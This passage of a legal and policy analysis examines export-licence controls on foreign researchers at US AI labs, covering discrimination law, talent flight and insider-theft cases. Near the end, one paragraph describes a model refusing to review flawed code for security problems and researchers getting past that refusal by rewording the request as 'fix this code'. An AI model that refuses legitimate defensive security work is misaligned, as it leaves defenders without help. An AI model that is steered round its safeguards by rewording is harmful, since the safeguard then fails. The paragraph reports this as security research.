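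If courts rejected ECRA as a basis, the government might turn to IEEPA, which covers many kinds of dealings in which a foreign national has an interest. According to the Harvard essay, IEEPA would have been an even weaker basis for the June order. It would be weaker still for a slowdown, because it requires an emergency whose source is wholly or largely abroad, and the AI development officials wanted to slow would be in California.

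### Retaliation against a critic

The APA exemption does not bar constitutional claims, and courts are very reluctant to read a statute as doing so. The constitutional claim that best fits a pretextual licence denial is retaliation, which means punishing someone for speech that the First Amendment protects.

Anthropic has already won such a case. On 27 August 2026, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled that the Pentagon acted illegally when it designated the company a supply-chain risk after their dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons. She found that officials wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" and had no articulable basis for believing that it would sabotage its own model (Huamani 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*).

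In a separate, narrower case, a divided D.C. Circuit panel ruled the other way, finding the Pentagon justified in citing national-security concerns to exclude Claude from its supply chain (Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*). Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the decision exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Because one court saw retaliation and another saw caution in much the same conduct, the choice of court could matter a great deal to a lab that suspected the stated reason for a licence denial was a pretext.

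Retaliation law would do little for a lab if the government wanted to slow AI in general, because BIS would be refusing licences to critics and supporters alike, and no company could show that it was being punished for its opinions. A slowdown might be hardest to challenge if it applied to every company and officials described it as protection against diversion.

### Code and weights as speech

When BIS requires a licence before an engineer may explain a method to a colleague, it restricts speech in advance. Courts are usually hostile to such prior restraints. In the 1990s two academics sued over export controls on encryption, arguing that the First Amendment protected their code.

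Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program and a paper explaining it, and the government told him he needed a licence. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled two to one that his source code was expression. It held that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint because officials had almost unlimited discretion, faced no firm deadline and were not subject to meaningful court review. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion to rehear the case with more judges, but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing took place. *Bernstein* is still often quoted, but it is not binding precedent.

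Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website. The Commerce Department let him export a printed book chapter containing such code but demanded a licence for the electronic version. In 2000 the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But because code also makes computers do things, the court applied a test that is easier for the government to meet than the one for pure speech. Under that test, the government must have a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and must restrict no more speech than it needs to.

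These cases are fairly helpful to a lab seeking protection for its training code and its engineers' conversations, because people use both to explain ideas to each other. The licensing rules also still have the faults that troubled the *Bernstein* panel. ECRA's exemption from judicial review protects BIS well against ordinary claims, but it would weaken the agency's defence against a First Amendment claim.

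But Bernstein and Junger wanted to share information with the public. A court may have less sympathy for a closed lab that wants to share information only with selected employees. The Ninth Circuit had already upheld controls on privately shared technical data in *United States v. Edler Industries* (1978), which involved a company that helped French firms make missile parts. To avoid a conflict with the First Amendment, the court read the law as covering only data closely tied to weapons. Training methods for a general-purpose model are much less closely tied to weapons than such data.

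Weights are harder to defend as speech. No person writes them or can read them as a statement, and they are mainly used to run the model. The Sixth Circuit compared source code to a musical score, which means little to most people but communicates something to musicians. Researchers study weights to learn how a model works, so the comparison isn't hopeless, but an engineer learns far less from opening the file than Junger's readers would have learned from his code. A court could treat weights as a functional object rather than speech, or give them slight protection and still uphold the control.

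An open policy of slowing AI might be easier to defend under the First Amendment than under ECRA. Preventing an AI disaster is surely a substantial government interest, and it is unrelated to suppressing ideas. The government would still have to show that barring foreign staff from discussing a method is a sensible way to prevent a disaster, which is difficult when citizens may discuss the same method freely.

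### Treating foreign researchers differently

The Constitution's guarantee of equal protection covers non-citizens, but it constrains the federal government much less than it does the states. In *Mathews v. Diaz* (1976), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that denied some Medicare benefits to non-citizens unless they were permanent residents who had lived in the country for five years. The Court reasoned that Congress and the president need wide discretion over immigration and foreign relations, and asked only whether the rule was reasonable.

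A licence requirement for all foreign persons would very probably pass this test. One limited to Chinese nationals probably would too. During the 1979 hostage crisis, the D.C. Circuit upheld an order that required only Iranian students to report to the immigration authorities. An employee's claim that the lab itself had discriminated would come under employment law, which is much stricter.

*Hampton v. Mow Sun Wong*, which the Supreme Court decided on the same day as *Diaz*, is more favourable to foreign researchers. The Civil Service Commission had barred non-citizens from most federal jobs, and five Chinese permanent residents sued. The government suggested that the ban might encourage people to become citizens or give the president something to bargain with in treaty talks. The justices struck it down by five votes to four, reasoning that those interests might have justified a ban by Congress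 or the president but were not the Commission's responsibility.

BIS's job is to control exports for security and foreign-policy reasons, so if it cited diversion as its reason for denying a licence, a court would probably believe it. If BIS instead said it wanted to slow AI, a researcher could argue that the pace of American research is outside an export agency's responsibilities, just as treaties were outside the Civil Service Commission's.

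Within months of *Hampton*, President Ford issued an executive order that again excluded most non-citizens from the civil service. Lower courts upheld it because the president had now made the decision himself. A president could likewise personally order BIS to refuse the labs' licences. That might satisfy *Hampton*, but only Congress can add slowing AI to ECRA's purposes.

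## Would employers be pushed into unlawful discrimination?

Deemed-export licensing would probably push some labs into unlawful discrimination, though it doesn't require it. A lab complies if it keeps controlled technology from foreign persons until BIS licenses them. Employers have repeatedly gone further and turned away green-card holders, refugees and people with asylum, who don't need a licence, and the Justice Department has fined several of these employers. Since 2025 the department has concentrated on employers that favour visa holders, so a lab that wrongly excluded these groups would now run less risk of a fine.

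The penalties also encourage labs to exclude too many people. ECRA allows a civil penalty of up to $300,000 for each violation, or twice the value of the transaction if that is more, and a wilful violation can lead to prison. By contrast, Honda Aircraft paid $44,626 in total for at least 25 unlawful job adverts. A lab's lawyers would worry much more about an export violation than a discrimination claim.

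### The two laws

The first law is section 1324b of title 8 of the U.S. Code, *Unfair immigration-related employment practices*, which is part of the Immigration and Nationality Act. It forbids all but the smallest employers from discriminating by citizenship status when they hire, recruit or dismiss people. This ban protects US citizens and nationals, most green-card holders, refugees and people with asylum, but not people on work or student visas.

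Section 1324b makes an exception for discrimination that a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires. Export rules seldom require it. The Justice Department's *How to Avoid Immigration-Related Discrimination when Complying with U.S. Export Control Laws* (2024) states that the EAR and the State Department's weapons rules contain no hiring requirements. If the president ordered that only citizens could work on frontier models, the exception would probably apply, and labs could lawfully exclude green-card holders from those jobs.

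Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans employment discrimination based on national origin or race. It protects visa holders as well as citizens, and it covers pay, assignments and working conditions as well as hiring and firing. It doesn't mention citizenship, and in *Espinoza v. Farah Manufacturing* (1973), the Supreme Court held that a Texas clothing company could refuse to hire a Mexican citizen because she wasn't a US citizen. Nearly all the workers in the division she had applied to were of Mexican origin, which suggested the company had no objection to her ancestry. But the Court said a citizenship rule would be unlawful if it had the purpose or effect of discriminating by national origin.

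Title VII has a national-security exception that lets an employer refuse to hire someone, or remove them from a position, if the job or access to the premises is subject to a federal security requirement they haven't met. A job that needs a security clearance clearly qualifies. A job that needs a deemed-export licence fits the exception less naturally, because the EAR restrict the release of technology rather than who may hold a job or enter a building.

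Section 1324b protects largely the same people that the EAR exempt from licensing, because the EAR's definition of a foreign person refers to that section. A lab can show green-card holders all of its controlled work without a licence, so barring them from it gains the lab nothing under export law and may break discrimination law.

Some green-card holders need no licence under the EAR but aren't protected from citizenship-status discrimination by section 1324b. A green-card holder loses that protection if she doesn't apply for citizenship within six months of becoming eligible, which usually happens after five years. The Justice Department's *Understanding the Immigration and Nationality Act's Anti-Discrimination Provision* accordingly lists only "recent" permanent residents as protected. Her exemption under the EAR has no such deadline. Chinese and Indian citizens have a strong reason to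 delay applying, because neither country allows dual citizenship. An Indian engineer who has had a green card for eight years may therefore need no licence to work with controlled code but have no claim for citizenship-status discrimination if a lab rejects her.

### Three rejected applicants

Suppose BIS controls exports of unpublished training code to China, and a lab wants someone to maintain that code. Three people apply, all born in Shanghai and well qualified. One is a Chinese citizen on a student visa, another is a Chinese citizen who received her green card last year, and the third became a US citizen ten years ago. The lab rejects all three, giving export controls as the reason.

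The lab can probably defend refusing the visa holder. She can't do the job without a licence, and BIS might take eight months to decide on the application. Section 1324b doesn't protect her from citizenship-status discrimination, and neither statute expressly obliges the lab to apply for a licence on her behalf. Under *Espinoza*, turning her down because of her citizenship is not by itself national-origin discrimination.

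Her case would be much stronger if the lab had hired a Russian citizen who also needed a licence, or if the code was EAR99. The lab's reason would then look like an excuse, and a court could infer that it had rejected her for being Chinese. Most training code is EAR99 as of December 2026, so a lab that said it needed a licence would usually be wrong. She might also have a claim under section 1981, a civil-rights law from 1866 that gives everyone in the country the same right to make contracts as "white citizens". Some federal courts have applied it to private employers that reject non-citizens, though a genuine licence requirement would still help the lab.

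Rejecting the green-card holder is much harder to defend. The lab could have shown her the code on her first day, and she got her green card recently enough for section 1324b to protect her. The provision that lets employers choose a US citizen over an equally qualified non-citizen wouldn't help the lab, because it applies only to a choice between two such candidates, and the lab ruled her out over a licence she didn't need. In a similar case, the rocket-engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne settled after it failed to consider a permanent resident for a mechanic's job because of his immigration status, according to the Justice Department.

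The lab has no export-law defence for rejecting the US citizen, because she isn't a foreign person. She differs from other American applicants only in having been born in China. Under Title VII she would only have to show that her national origin was a motivating factor, even if the lab had other reasons too. The national-security exception would help the lab only if the job required something like a security clearance and she had failed to get one.

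A lab might instead hire all three but keep them off the training code. The EAR require this for the visa holder until BIS grants a licence. They don't require it for the green-card holder, but restricting her access may not violate section 1324b, because the section's ban on citizenship-status discrimination covers only hiring, recruitment and dismissal. A judge can order an employer to lift restrictions on an employee's assignments, but only after finding that the employer violated the section. The green-card holder would probably have to rely on Title VII and show that the lab treated her differently because of her national origin, for instance by giving a French green-card holder full access. This gap in section 1324b matters because a lab facing licence denials is more likely to restrict its existing staff's access than to dismiss them.

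### Fines for misreading export law

Several employers have made these mistakes, including two large law firms. In 2017 Clifford Chance was filling 36 positions to review documents that fell under the State Department's weapons rules. It excluded non-citizens and US citizens with a second nationality, and removed three people from the project. The Justice Department concluded that the firm had misunderstood the rules, which let any US citizen see the documents. In a 2018 settlement, Clifford Chance agreed to pay a $132,000 penalty and offer the three their lost wages.

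The law firm Arnold & Porter and a staffing company, Law Resources, made a similar mistake that autumn when they used citizenship to limit who could work on a document-review project. They paid $56,500 over the discrimination. The Justice Department also found that Law Resources had put a worker who objected on a do-not-hire list in retaliation. Engineers and recruiters at an AI lab would be at least as likely as these lawyers to get the rules wrong.

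Honda Aircraft, which makes business jets, published its 25 or more unlawful adverts between August 2015 and December 2016. Some of the jobs were open only to US citizens, and others only to citizens and green-card holders. The Justice Department said the company had misread both the EAR and the weapons rules. Honda agreed to remove the restrictions and pay the penalty. The department attributed both the Clifford Chance and Honda violations to misunderstandings but still demanded fines, so a lab couldn't count on an honest mistake to protect it.

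General Motors broke the law while checking people it had already decided to hire. Until at least September 2021, it required green-card holders to show an unexpired foreign passport as a condition of employment. The passport was unnecessary because a green card is enough to show that its holder doesn't need an export licence. For about two years, the company had also combined its export check with the ordinary check on permission to work, and demanded specific documents from newly hired non-citizens. The Justice Department announced a $365,000 penalty in April 2023.

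Alongside that settlement, the department issued its guidance for employers, which it revised in March 2024. The guidance advises employers not to tell applicants that export rules require a particular citizenship, and to check status for export purposes only when a job involves controlled items. If BIS controlled training code, that check would cover most of a lab's researchers. Employers should also keep the check separate from Form I-9, which proves permission to work, because employees can choose which documents to show for the I-9.

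An employer's I-9 records may not show who is a foreign person. A lab knows which staff have visas it sponsors, but a refugee may have shown only a driving licence and a Social Security card. A letter like the one Anthropic received in June 2026, with about ninety minutes to comply, would leave no time to ask everyone properly. The safest response under export law would be to cut off anyone whose status was unclear, probably including some people who needed no licence.

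### The SpaceX case and the change since 2025

The largest of these cases ended without a ruling on whether the employer had discriminated. In August 2023 the Justice Department sued SpaceX, alleging that from at least September 2018 to May 2022 the company had discouraged refugees and people granted asylum from applying and had refused to consider or hire them. SpaceX had said in job adverts and public statements that export law allowed it to hire only citizens and green-card holders. The jobs ranged from rocket engineer to barista and dishwasher. The department sought back pay, civil penalties and changes to SpaceX's hiring policies.

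Administrative judges inside the Justice Department hear section 1324b cases. A federal court in Texas froze the proceedings against SpaceX after the company argued that this system was probably unconstitutional. Bloomberg Law's *DOJ Suit Over Alleged SpaceX Immigrant Hiring Bias Dropped* (2025) reports that the case was on hold for more than a year. In February 2025, a month after President Trump returned to office, the department asked to drop the case, and SpaceX paid no penalty. The administrative judge dismissed the complaint on 24 February "with prejudice", meaning that the department can't bring it again, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DOJ drops case against SpaceX for discriminatory hiring practices against immigrants* (2025).

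The Justice Department has since used the same statute mainly against employers that prefer people on temporary visas, whom it targets through the Protecting U.S. Workers Initiative it relaunched in 2025. Under the initiative, one company agreed to pay $71,916 over job adverts that shut out US workers, and the department warned other employers that "the days of the federal government looking the other way" were over.

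In August 2026 OpenAI became the best-known employer to settle under the initiative, when it and its subsidiary Statsig agreed to pay $3.2 million. The case concerned fewer than ten jobs in PERM, the usual first step in sponsoring foreign staff for green cards. OpenAI had left these jobs off its public careers website, required applicants to send paper forms by post and advertised on the radio late at night, according to the Justice Department's *Civil Rights Division Secures Settlement with OpenAI for Discriminating Against U.S. Workers*. The Star's *OpenAI pays $3.2 million in US probe over hiring foreign workers* (2026) reports that the company denied wrongdoing. In October the grocery-delivery company Instacart settled similar claims for $5 million, according to ABC News' *Instacart settles federal claims of discrimination against US-born job seekers* (2026).

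These cases make licensing harder for labs to manage. A lab facing denials would want to sponsor its foreign researchers for green cards as quickly as possible. But PERM requires a genuine search for US workers, and the OpenAI settlement shows that the government is now looking closely at how labs conduct that search. Only some of the lab's researchers could avoid PERM by petitioning for themselves.

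A lab that rejected visa holders because they needed licences would be acting in line with the department's current priorities. Rejecting green-card holders or refugees is still unlawful, as it was in 2023. Rejected applicants can still file a charge within 180 days. If they allege intentional discrimination and the department doesn't act, they can take the case to an administrative judge themselves, though the doubts SpaceX raised about those judges make that route less reliable. Those doubts don't affect Title VII cases, which go to the ordinary federal courts.

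### California's limits on background checks

To avoid judging people by nationality, a lab might investigate each employee's foreign ties. Most leading labs have their headquarters in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act limits such investigations when an employer pays an outside firm to report on someone's character, reputation or way of life. The employee has rights to notice, consent and a copy of the report, and can recover at least $10,000 for a violation.

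An employer doesn't have to give notice or get consent before commissioning a report on an employee it suspects of wrongdoing. If a lab's security team sees an engineer copying weights to a private drive, the lab can hire an investigator without telling him. The lab can't use this exemption for routine checks on every Chinese employee, because being Chinese is not evidence of misconduct. It could use its own security staff for those checks, though it would generally still have to give each employee any public records it collected.

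Just Security proposes that Congress override these procedures for defined sensitive jobs at AI labs and leave them in force for everyone else. That would make checks easier to keep confidential, but it wouldn't determine which staff should be checked. A lab that investigated only its Chinese-born staff would risk violating Title VII even if every investigation followed California's procedures.

Just Security bases its proposal for vetting staff by their contacts and conduct partly on a State Department rule that lets certain foreign companies share weapons technology with employees after screening them for "substantive contacts" with particular countries, including regular travel there. Such vetting could still affect some groups more than others. An engineer whose parents live in Wuhan will travel to China more often than a colleague whose parents live in Ohio. Unless the lab treats family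 visits as innocent in themselves, it will investigate mostly people of Chinese descent.

### Fear among scientists of Chinese descent

The best evidence of how such scrutiny affects people comes from the China Initiative, which the Justice Department began in 2018 to combat economic espionage and technology theft for China. Prosecutors charged several university scientists with hiding links to Chinese institutions, not with spying. In January 2021 they arrested Gang Chen, an MIT engineer and naturalised US citizen, and dropped the case a year later. The department ended the programme in February 2022, after critics said it had encouraged racial profiling.

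*Racial Profiling Among Scientists of Chinese Descent* (Lee and Li, 2021) surveyed 1,949 faculty members, postdoctoral researchers and graduate students at 83 US research universities while the programme was running. About 51% of those of Chinese descent reported considerable fear or anxiety about government surveillance, compared with about 12% of the other scientists. About 42% felt the government had racially profiled them, compared with 9% of the others.

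*Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 1,304 Chinese-American academics, conducted between December 2021 and March 2022, as the programme was ending. Of the respondents, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers, 42% were afraid to conduct research in the United States and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had held federal grants, 45% now avoided applying for them. Yet 89% of respondents said they wanted to contribute to American leadership in science and technology.

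Organisations that campaign for Chinese-American scholars were involved in both surveys, and worried scientists may have been more likely to respond. This probably inflates the percentages somewhat. It is less likely to explain the whole gap in Lee and Li's survey, where Chinese scientists were more than four times as likely as other scientists to report fear. Neither survey shows how long the fear lasted after the programme ended.

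It is harder to say how far the findings apply to licensing at AI labs. The academics feared criminal charges, whereas a lab researcher whose licence BIS refuses loses access to some files and meetings but isn't accused of wrongdoing, so licensing would probably cause less fear. But many of the academics who felt unsafe were US citizens or green-card holders, so the effects at a lab may also reach people who don't need licences. A Chinese-American engineer who watches her Chinese colleagues lose access may reasonably wonder whether her managers trust her.

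### Does a citizenship test discriminate by ethnicity?

Defenders of the rule can say that it depends on citizenship and residency, not ethnicity. This accurately describes the EAR, since BIS rejected a test based on country of birth. *Espinoza* also supports the defence, since it allows employers to distinguish citizenship from national origin. The State Department's weapons rules come closer to a test of origin, because they count every citizenship a person has ever held, as Vedder Price's *Navigating Export Compliance and Anti-Discrimination* (2019) points out.

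The defence is weaker on the rule's effects. Chinese nationals could make up 30% to 60% of the lab staff who need licences, and nearly all of them are ethnically Chinese. A control that covered only China would fall almost entirely on one ethnic group. A worldwide control would affect ethnic groups more evenly, because French and Canadian staff would need licences too, but it would shut out more people. Birthplace would matter again if BIS approved licences for most Canadians but delayed them for Canadians born in China.

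A lab that refused to hire anyone who needed a licence could face a claim of disparate impact. Under Title VII, an employer whose policy has an unequal effect on people of one national origin must show that the policy is job-related and necessary for its business. The lab could reasonably argue that it needs people who can start work. The applicants could answer that the lab should have applied for licences, especially if BIS was granting most of them quickly. If the government was deliberately delaying applications to slow the labs, that answer would be much less persuasive and the lab's defence would be stronger.

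President Trump told federal agencies in April 2025 to give disparate-impact cases the lowest priority, so applicants would probably have to bring such claims themselves. A Chinese-born US citizen rejected by a lab wouldn't need to argue disparate impact. The lab couldn't justify excluding her by saying that the rule is based on citizenship, because she already meets any citizenship requirement.

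## What would it cost in talent, and what security would it buy?

If the government denied licences to slow frontier AI labs, most of the affected researchers would probably stay in the United States at first, but more would leave the longer the denials lasted. A few might take what they knew to Chinese companies, speeding up AI development that US officials cannot control. The denials would also give limited protection against theft, because several of the engineers accused of stealing technology from American companies were US citizens or green-card holders, who need no licence.

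### Who stays and who leaves

CSET found in 2019 that about 90% of international students with new AI doctorates from US universities took a job in the country, and that more than 80% stayed for at least five years. The rate exceeded 90% for students from China, India, Iran and Taiwan, but was around 75% for Europeans.

The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), a federal agency, has newer figures that cover all of science and engineering. Its *U.S. stay rates for S&E doctorates holding temporary U.S. visas* gives the share of these graduates who were still in the United States in 2023.

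| Citizenship at graduation | Graduated 2017–19 | Graduated 2012–14 |
|---|---|---|
| Iran | 97% | 96% |
| India | 86% | 75% |
| China | 83% | 85% |
| Taiwan | 68% | 66% |
| Canada | 59% | 62% |
| South Korea | 50% | 45% |
| All countries | 73% | 68% |

For computer science and mathematics, the figures were 75% and 76%.

The agency also asks new doctoral graduates whether they intend to stay, and for the two largest groups the answers have been fairly accurate. According to NCSES's *Research doctorate recipients with temporary visas intending to stay*, about 79% of Chinese graduates in 2018 and 2019 planned to stay, as did 86% to 87% of Indians. The Chinese figure fell to 74% in 2021 and returned to 79% by 2024. The dip is weak evidence about the effect of the Justice Department's China Initiative or the pandemic, because both were under way in 2021.

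Vaguer statements about leaving are a much worse guide to whether people will leave. Most of the Chinese-American academics surveyed as the China Initiative was ending had thought about leaving the United States, but nearly nine in ten of the Chinese-origin AI researchers whom Sheehan and Zhuang followed stayed.

The NCSES figures end before the visa restrictions and research cuts of 2025, and behaviour may have changed since. *Physics PhDs Are Leaving the US at a Record-high Rate* (Zhang, 2026) reports that physicists who graduated in 2025 left the US at the highest rate in thirty years. The rate for non-citizens nearly doubled from the previous year. The share of US citizens leaving also rose, to about 12%, and visa policy can't explain that rise. Physicists probably depend more on federal grants than AI engineers do, so the rise may be smaller in AI.

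Carnegie found that the American share of top AI researchers has fallen since 2022. This is even harder to interpret, because the share would fall if China trained more of its own researchers and nobody left the United States.

The $100,000 H-1B fee announced in September 2025 is a more direct test of how the labs respond to a barrier. Clemens, Neufeld and Nice (2025) predicted that the fee and other new policies would "without doubt" deter many international students. They may be right, but the fee didn't stop OpenAI and Anthropic from filing more applications. The labs couldn't pay to avoid a licence denial, so denials would probably affect their recruitment more than the fee has.

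The stay rates also describe people who were free to do the work they had trained for. A researcher who loses access to her own project has much more reason to leave. Canadians and Europeans would probably leave first, because they already leave at higher rates. A worldwide control might therefore drive out the people who worry security officials least, while most of the Chinese researchers stayed.

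### Where a displaced researcher could go

A researcher who can't get a licence doesn't have to leave, since the lab can keep paying her to do work that doesn't involve controlled technology. If the lab dismisses her while she is on an H-1B, she generally has up to sixty days to find another sponsor, change her visa status or leave the country. The lab can avoid this by employing her until she gets a green card, which would be much easier with a French engineer than with an Indian one, because Indians usually wait far longer.

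Her simplest move would be to an American university. Research she is free to publish is outside the EAR, so she could work on training methods without a licence as long as she kept her old employer's secrets. She would have far fewer chips there and contribute less to the frontier, which would slow a little. But her results would be public, so every lab could use them, including Chinese labs and the one she had left.

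An open-weight developer could give her more computing power, and anyone could then use the models it released. If BIS had restricted training code across the industry, she would need a licence for that developer's unpublished code too. If BIS had only sent letters to a few closed labs, she could start at once, and much of the work would move there.

If she joined a lab in Britain, Canada or France, her work would also mostly move with her. Google DeepMind in London could offer her much the same job, while Mistral in Paris and Cohere in Toronto have far less computing power than the leading American labs. Technology of US origin remains subject to the EAR abroad, so she couldn't lawfully tell new colleagues about controlled methods from her old job. But BIS would struggle to police such conversations abroad, and it would usually have no authority over what she invented there. The work would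 then be outside US oversight, though Britain might still provide some, since its AI Security Institute also tests frontier models.

Her old employer might open an office in Toronto to keep her. Hiring abroad is a natural way around a visa limit, but it works badly against an export control, which also covers technology shared with foreign offices. The Toronto office could avoid the control only by developing its own methods, which would take the lab extra time.

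Allied governments would have some reason to help foreign staff who lost access to American labs. Elly Rostoum, writing for CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, argues that these governments learned from the June 2026 order how dependent they were on American models. The staff would be among the best recruits for a country that wanted its own frontier lab.

If she went to a Chinese company, she would speed up development outside the control of US officials. Just Security calls China the main alternative destination for such researchers, and says Beijing recruits through programmes such as Qiming and has approached leading researchers with no ties to China. President Xi Jinping wants the country to have "competitive advantages in talent competition" by 2035. This is evidence that China is trying to attract talent, but it doesn't show how many AI researchers have moved.

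One engineer's job search, which came out at his trial, suggests that Chinese employers can be choosy. Linwei Ding worked on AI infrastructure at Google, and a recruiter put him in touch with six Chinese companies between 2021 and early 2022, according to The Wire China. Meituan thought he lacked experience with graphics chips. Another company worried that engineers used to Google's self-contained systems might adapt poorly elsewhere. A Beijing start-up, Rongshu, eventually offered him about $14,000 a month, a few months before ChatGPT appeared. Demand for engineers like him is surely greater now.

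The effect can be roughly estimated with the earlier formula for a lab's pace of progress. If 17 of the middle lab's 170 excluded researchers joined a Chinese lab with 500 research staff, the Chinese lab would gain two to four days of progress over six months, and the American lab would lose about 10 to 22 days. Judging by headcount alone, the world's frontier would still slow down.

But the formula leaves out what the 17 know. One of them might save her new colleagues months by telling them which approaches had already failed. The best-known precedent is Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist who studied and worked in the United States. The government revoked his security clearance in 1950. Five years later it let him leave for China, where he helped develop the country's first satellite and an intercontinental ballistic missile. His case shows that a single departure can matter a great deal, but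 people remember him because he was exceptional, so it can't show how much the average departure would matter.

### Safety and security researchers

Licence denials would also exclude staff who work on making models safer. Rozenshtein raised this danger in June 2026, but labs don't publish how many of their safety staff are foreign persons. If the share is about the same as in the rest of the lab, denials would slow safety and capability work about equally.

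Safety teams are often small, however, and can easily lose an essential member. A ten-person team that tests unreleased models for deception might include four people without green cards. If all four lose access, the lab can delay the next model until the other six have finished testing, or release it with less testing. Someone who wanted to slow AI for safety would hope for the delay, but a licence denial doesn't oblige the lab to choose it.

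The four could continue their work at a university with open-weight models, and some of what they learned would apply to closed models. But they couldn't examine their old lab's next model before its release, when the lab could still fix any problems they found.

BIS might try to solve this by approving safety researchers and refusing everyone else. That would be hard to administer, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product. Labs would have an incentive to classify jobs as safety work whenever they could, and officials would have to judge each claim.

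The June order gave some indication of the harm to security work, though most of it came from cutting off customers. Rostoum reports that Anthropic showed the disputed jailbreak research to Katie Moussouris, a well-known security expert. The researchers had taken open-source code with known weaknesses and added new code with deliberate flaws. Fable 5 refused to review it for security problems, so they asked the model to "fix this code". Moussouris concluded that the controls "harm US cybersecurity", because defenders need models to find and repair flaws this way. Anthropic asked for her opinion, but it is consistent with the objections of the many security executives who asked the government to lift the order. A rule that covered only staff would spare outside defenders and mainly affect the lab's own foreign security engineers.

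### The case of Linwei Ding

Ding's is also the best-documented case of an employee stealing AI secrets. A Chinese national, he joined Google in 2019 and worked on systems that link thousands of chips together to train large models. In May 2022, the month he first spoke to Rongshu's chairman, he began uploading confidential documents to a personal account. He pasted text and screenshots into a notes app on his work laptop and turned the notes into PDFs, which stripped out the labels that Google's monitoring software looked for.

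By December 2023 he had taken more than 14,000 pages and founded his own company in China. While he was there raising money, an intern scanned his badge at Google's California office. Google questioned him that December about 66 files he had uploaded, but closed the case after he signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential material. Google learned about his company a few weeks later from an outside tip.

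In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The Justice Department pointed to his application to a Chinese talent programme, in which he offered to help China build world-class computing infrastructure. But in August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts. He found too little evidence that Ding intended or knew his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

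The judge upheld the other seven counts, though he called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Ding received a sentence of one day short of a year in prison and two years of supervised release (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, he is appealing, and the State Department has sanctioned his business network.

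Licensing by nationality would probably not have stopped him. About a year after he joined Google, he was in the final stages of getting a green card, and The Wire China reported after the verdict that he could lose his green card. If he had it by May 2022, when the thefts began, as seems likely, Google would not have needed a licence to show him anything.

A licence requirement could have kept him away from Google's chip designs only until he got the green card, and BIS would very likely have approved a licence before then. If Google had applied in 2019, BIS would have seen an engineer with a master's degree from the University of Southern California and jobs at two American chip-design firms. BIS denied hardly any applications for Chinese nationals that year, and he didn't start talking to the recruiter in China until August 2020. Refusing every Chinese national would have kept him out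 only until his green card arrived, still about two years before the first theft.

Google's own records gave it better chances to catch Ding. His laptop was connecting from China while his badge was opening doors in California, and nobody noticed. This was partly because there was so much data to check, with one of Google's monitoring systems recording six million uploads and downloads a day. Vetting that asked about business interests abroad might also have helped, though he lied to the investigator who asked whether he had another job.

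It is unclear how much China gained from the theft. Prosecutors offered no evidence that he forwarded the documents to anyone, and a defence expert thought it very implausible that anyone could rebuild Google's system from them. Prosecutors did allege that he recorded himself explaining Google's technology and shared the video with a Chinese start-up programme.

### Citizens, green-card holders and hackers

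Another recent case mostly involves people the rule doesn't cover. In February 2026 prosecutors charged three Silicon Valley engineers with conspiring to steal trade secrets from Google and other companies. The Justice Department's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies* says they sent confidential data to unauthorised locations, including Iran. The secrets concerned mobile processors, not AI. All three have Iranian ties, but one became a US citizen around 2018 and another got a green card around 2019, according to Fox Business' *Silicon Valley engineers charged with stealing Google trade secrets*. Only the third, who was on a student visa, could have needed a deemed-export licence.

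The Justice Department reports that Chenguang Gong, a dual citizen of the United States and China, took more than 3,600 files from a research company, including technology for detecting missile launches, and received 46 months in prison. As a US citizen, he needed no licence under either the EAR or the State Department's stricter weapons rules.

The case most directly involving a frontier lab is still in the courts. In October 2026, the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at OpenAI, on suspicion of hiding a recorder in a conference room (CBS News, *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices*, 2026). Prosecutors cited his frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, and a judge at first refused to release him (Al-Monitor, *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*, 2026). A judge later ordered his release on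 a $1 million bond (AFP, *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case*, 2026).

OpenAI might not have needed a licence for him, since a Saudi citizen may hold a green card. Even a denial might not have prevented what prosecutors allege. It would have kept him out of controlled files and discussions, but the EAR wouldn't have stopped him from working in the building or walking into an empty conference room.

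Licensing also does nothing against overseas hackers, who don't apply for jobs at the labs and whose phishing emails work as well on citizens as on visa holders. In October 2024, OpenAI disclosed that a group with apparent links to China had tried to phish its employees (Fortune, 2024). China's government has repeatedly denied American accusations of hacking.

These few cases can't show how often each group steals. Prosecutors bring only the cases they discover, and they may look harder at some nationalities than at others. A foreign government may also have more power over its own citizens. China's National Intelligence Law requires them to support state intelligence work, and officials can pressure relatives at home. That is a good reason to look carefully at a Chinese citizen who can copy a model's weights, including one with a green card, whom the licensing rule doesn't cover.

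The possible security benefit depends heavily on how much more likely foreign persons are to steal than their colleagues. In the middle lab from the staff estimate, about 700 people work with controlled code or methods, of whom 170 are foreign persons. If everyone is equally likely to steal, refusing licences for all 170 removes 24% of the insider risk. If a foreign person is five times as likely to steal as a colleague, refusing them removes 62%, a substantial gain. Nobody knows the true ratio. Even in the second case, the lab would exclude 170 people to stop a very small number of thieves, and the risk from hackers would remain.

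Labs could secure the weights with much less loss of talent, because few foreign persons need to handle them. A strict rule for that small group is the most defensible limit by nationality.

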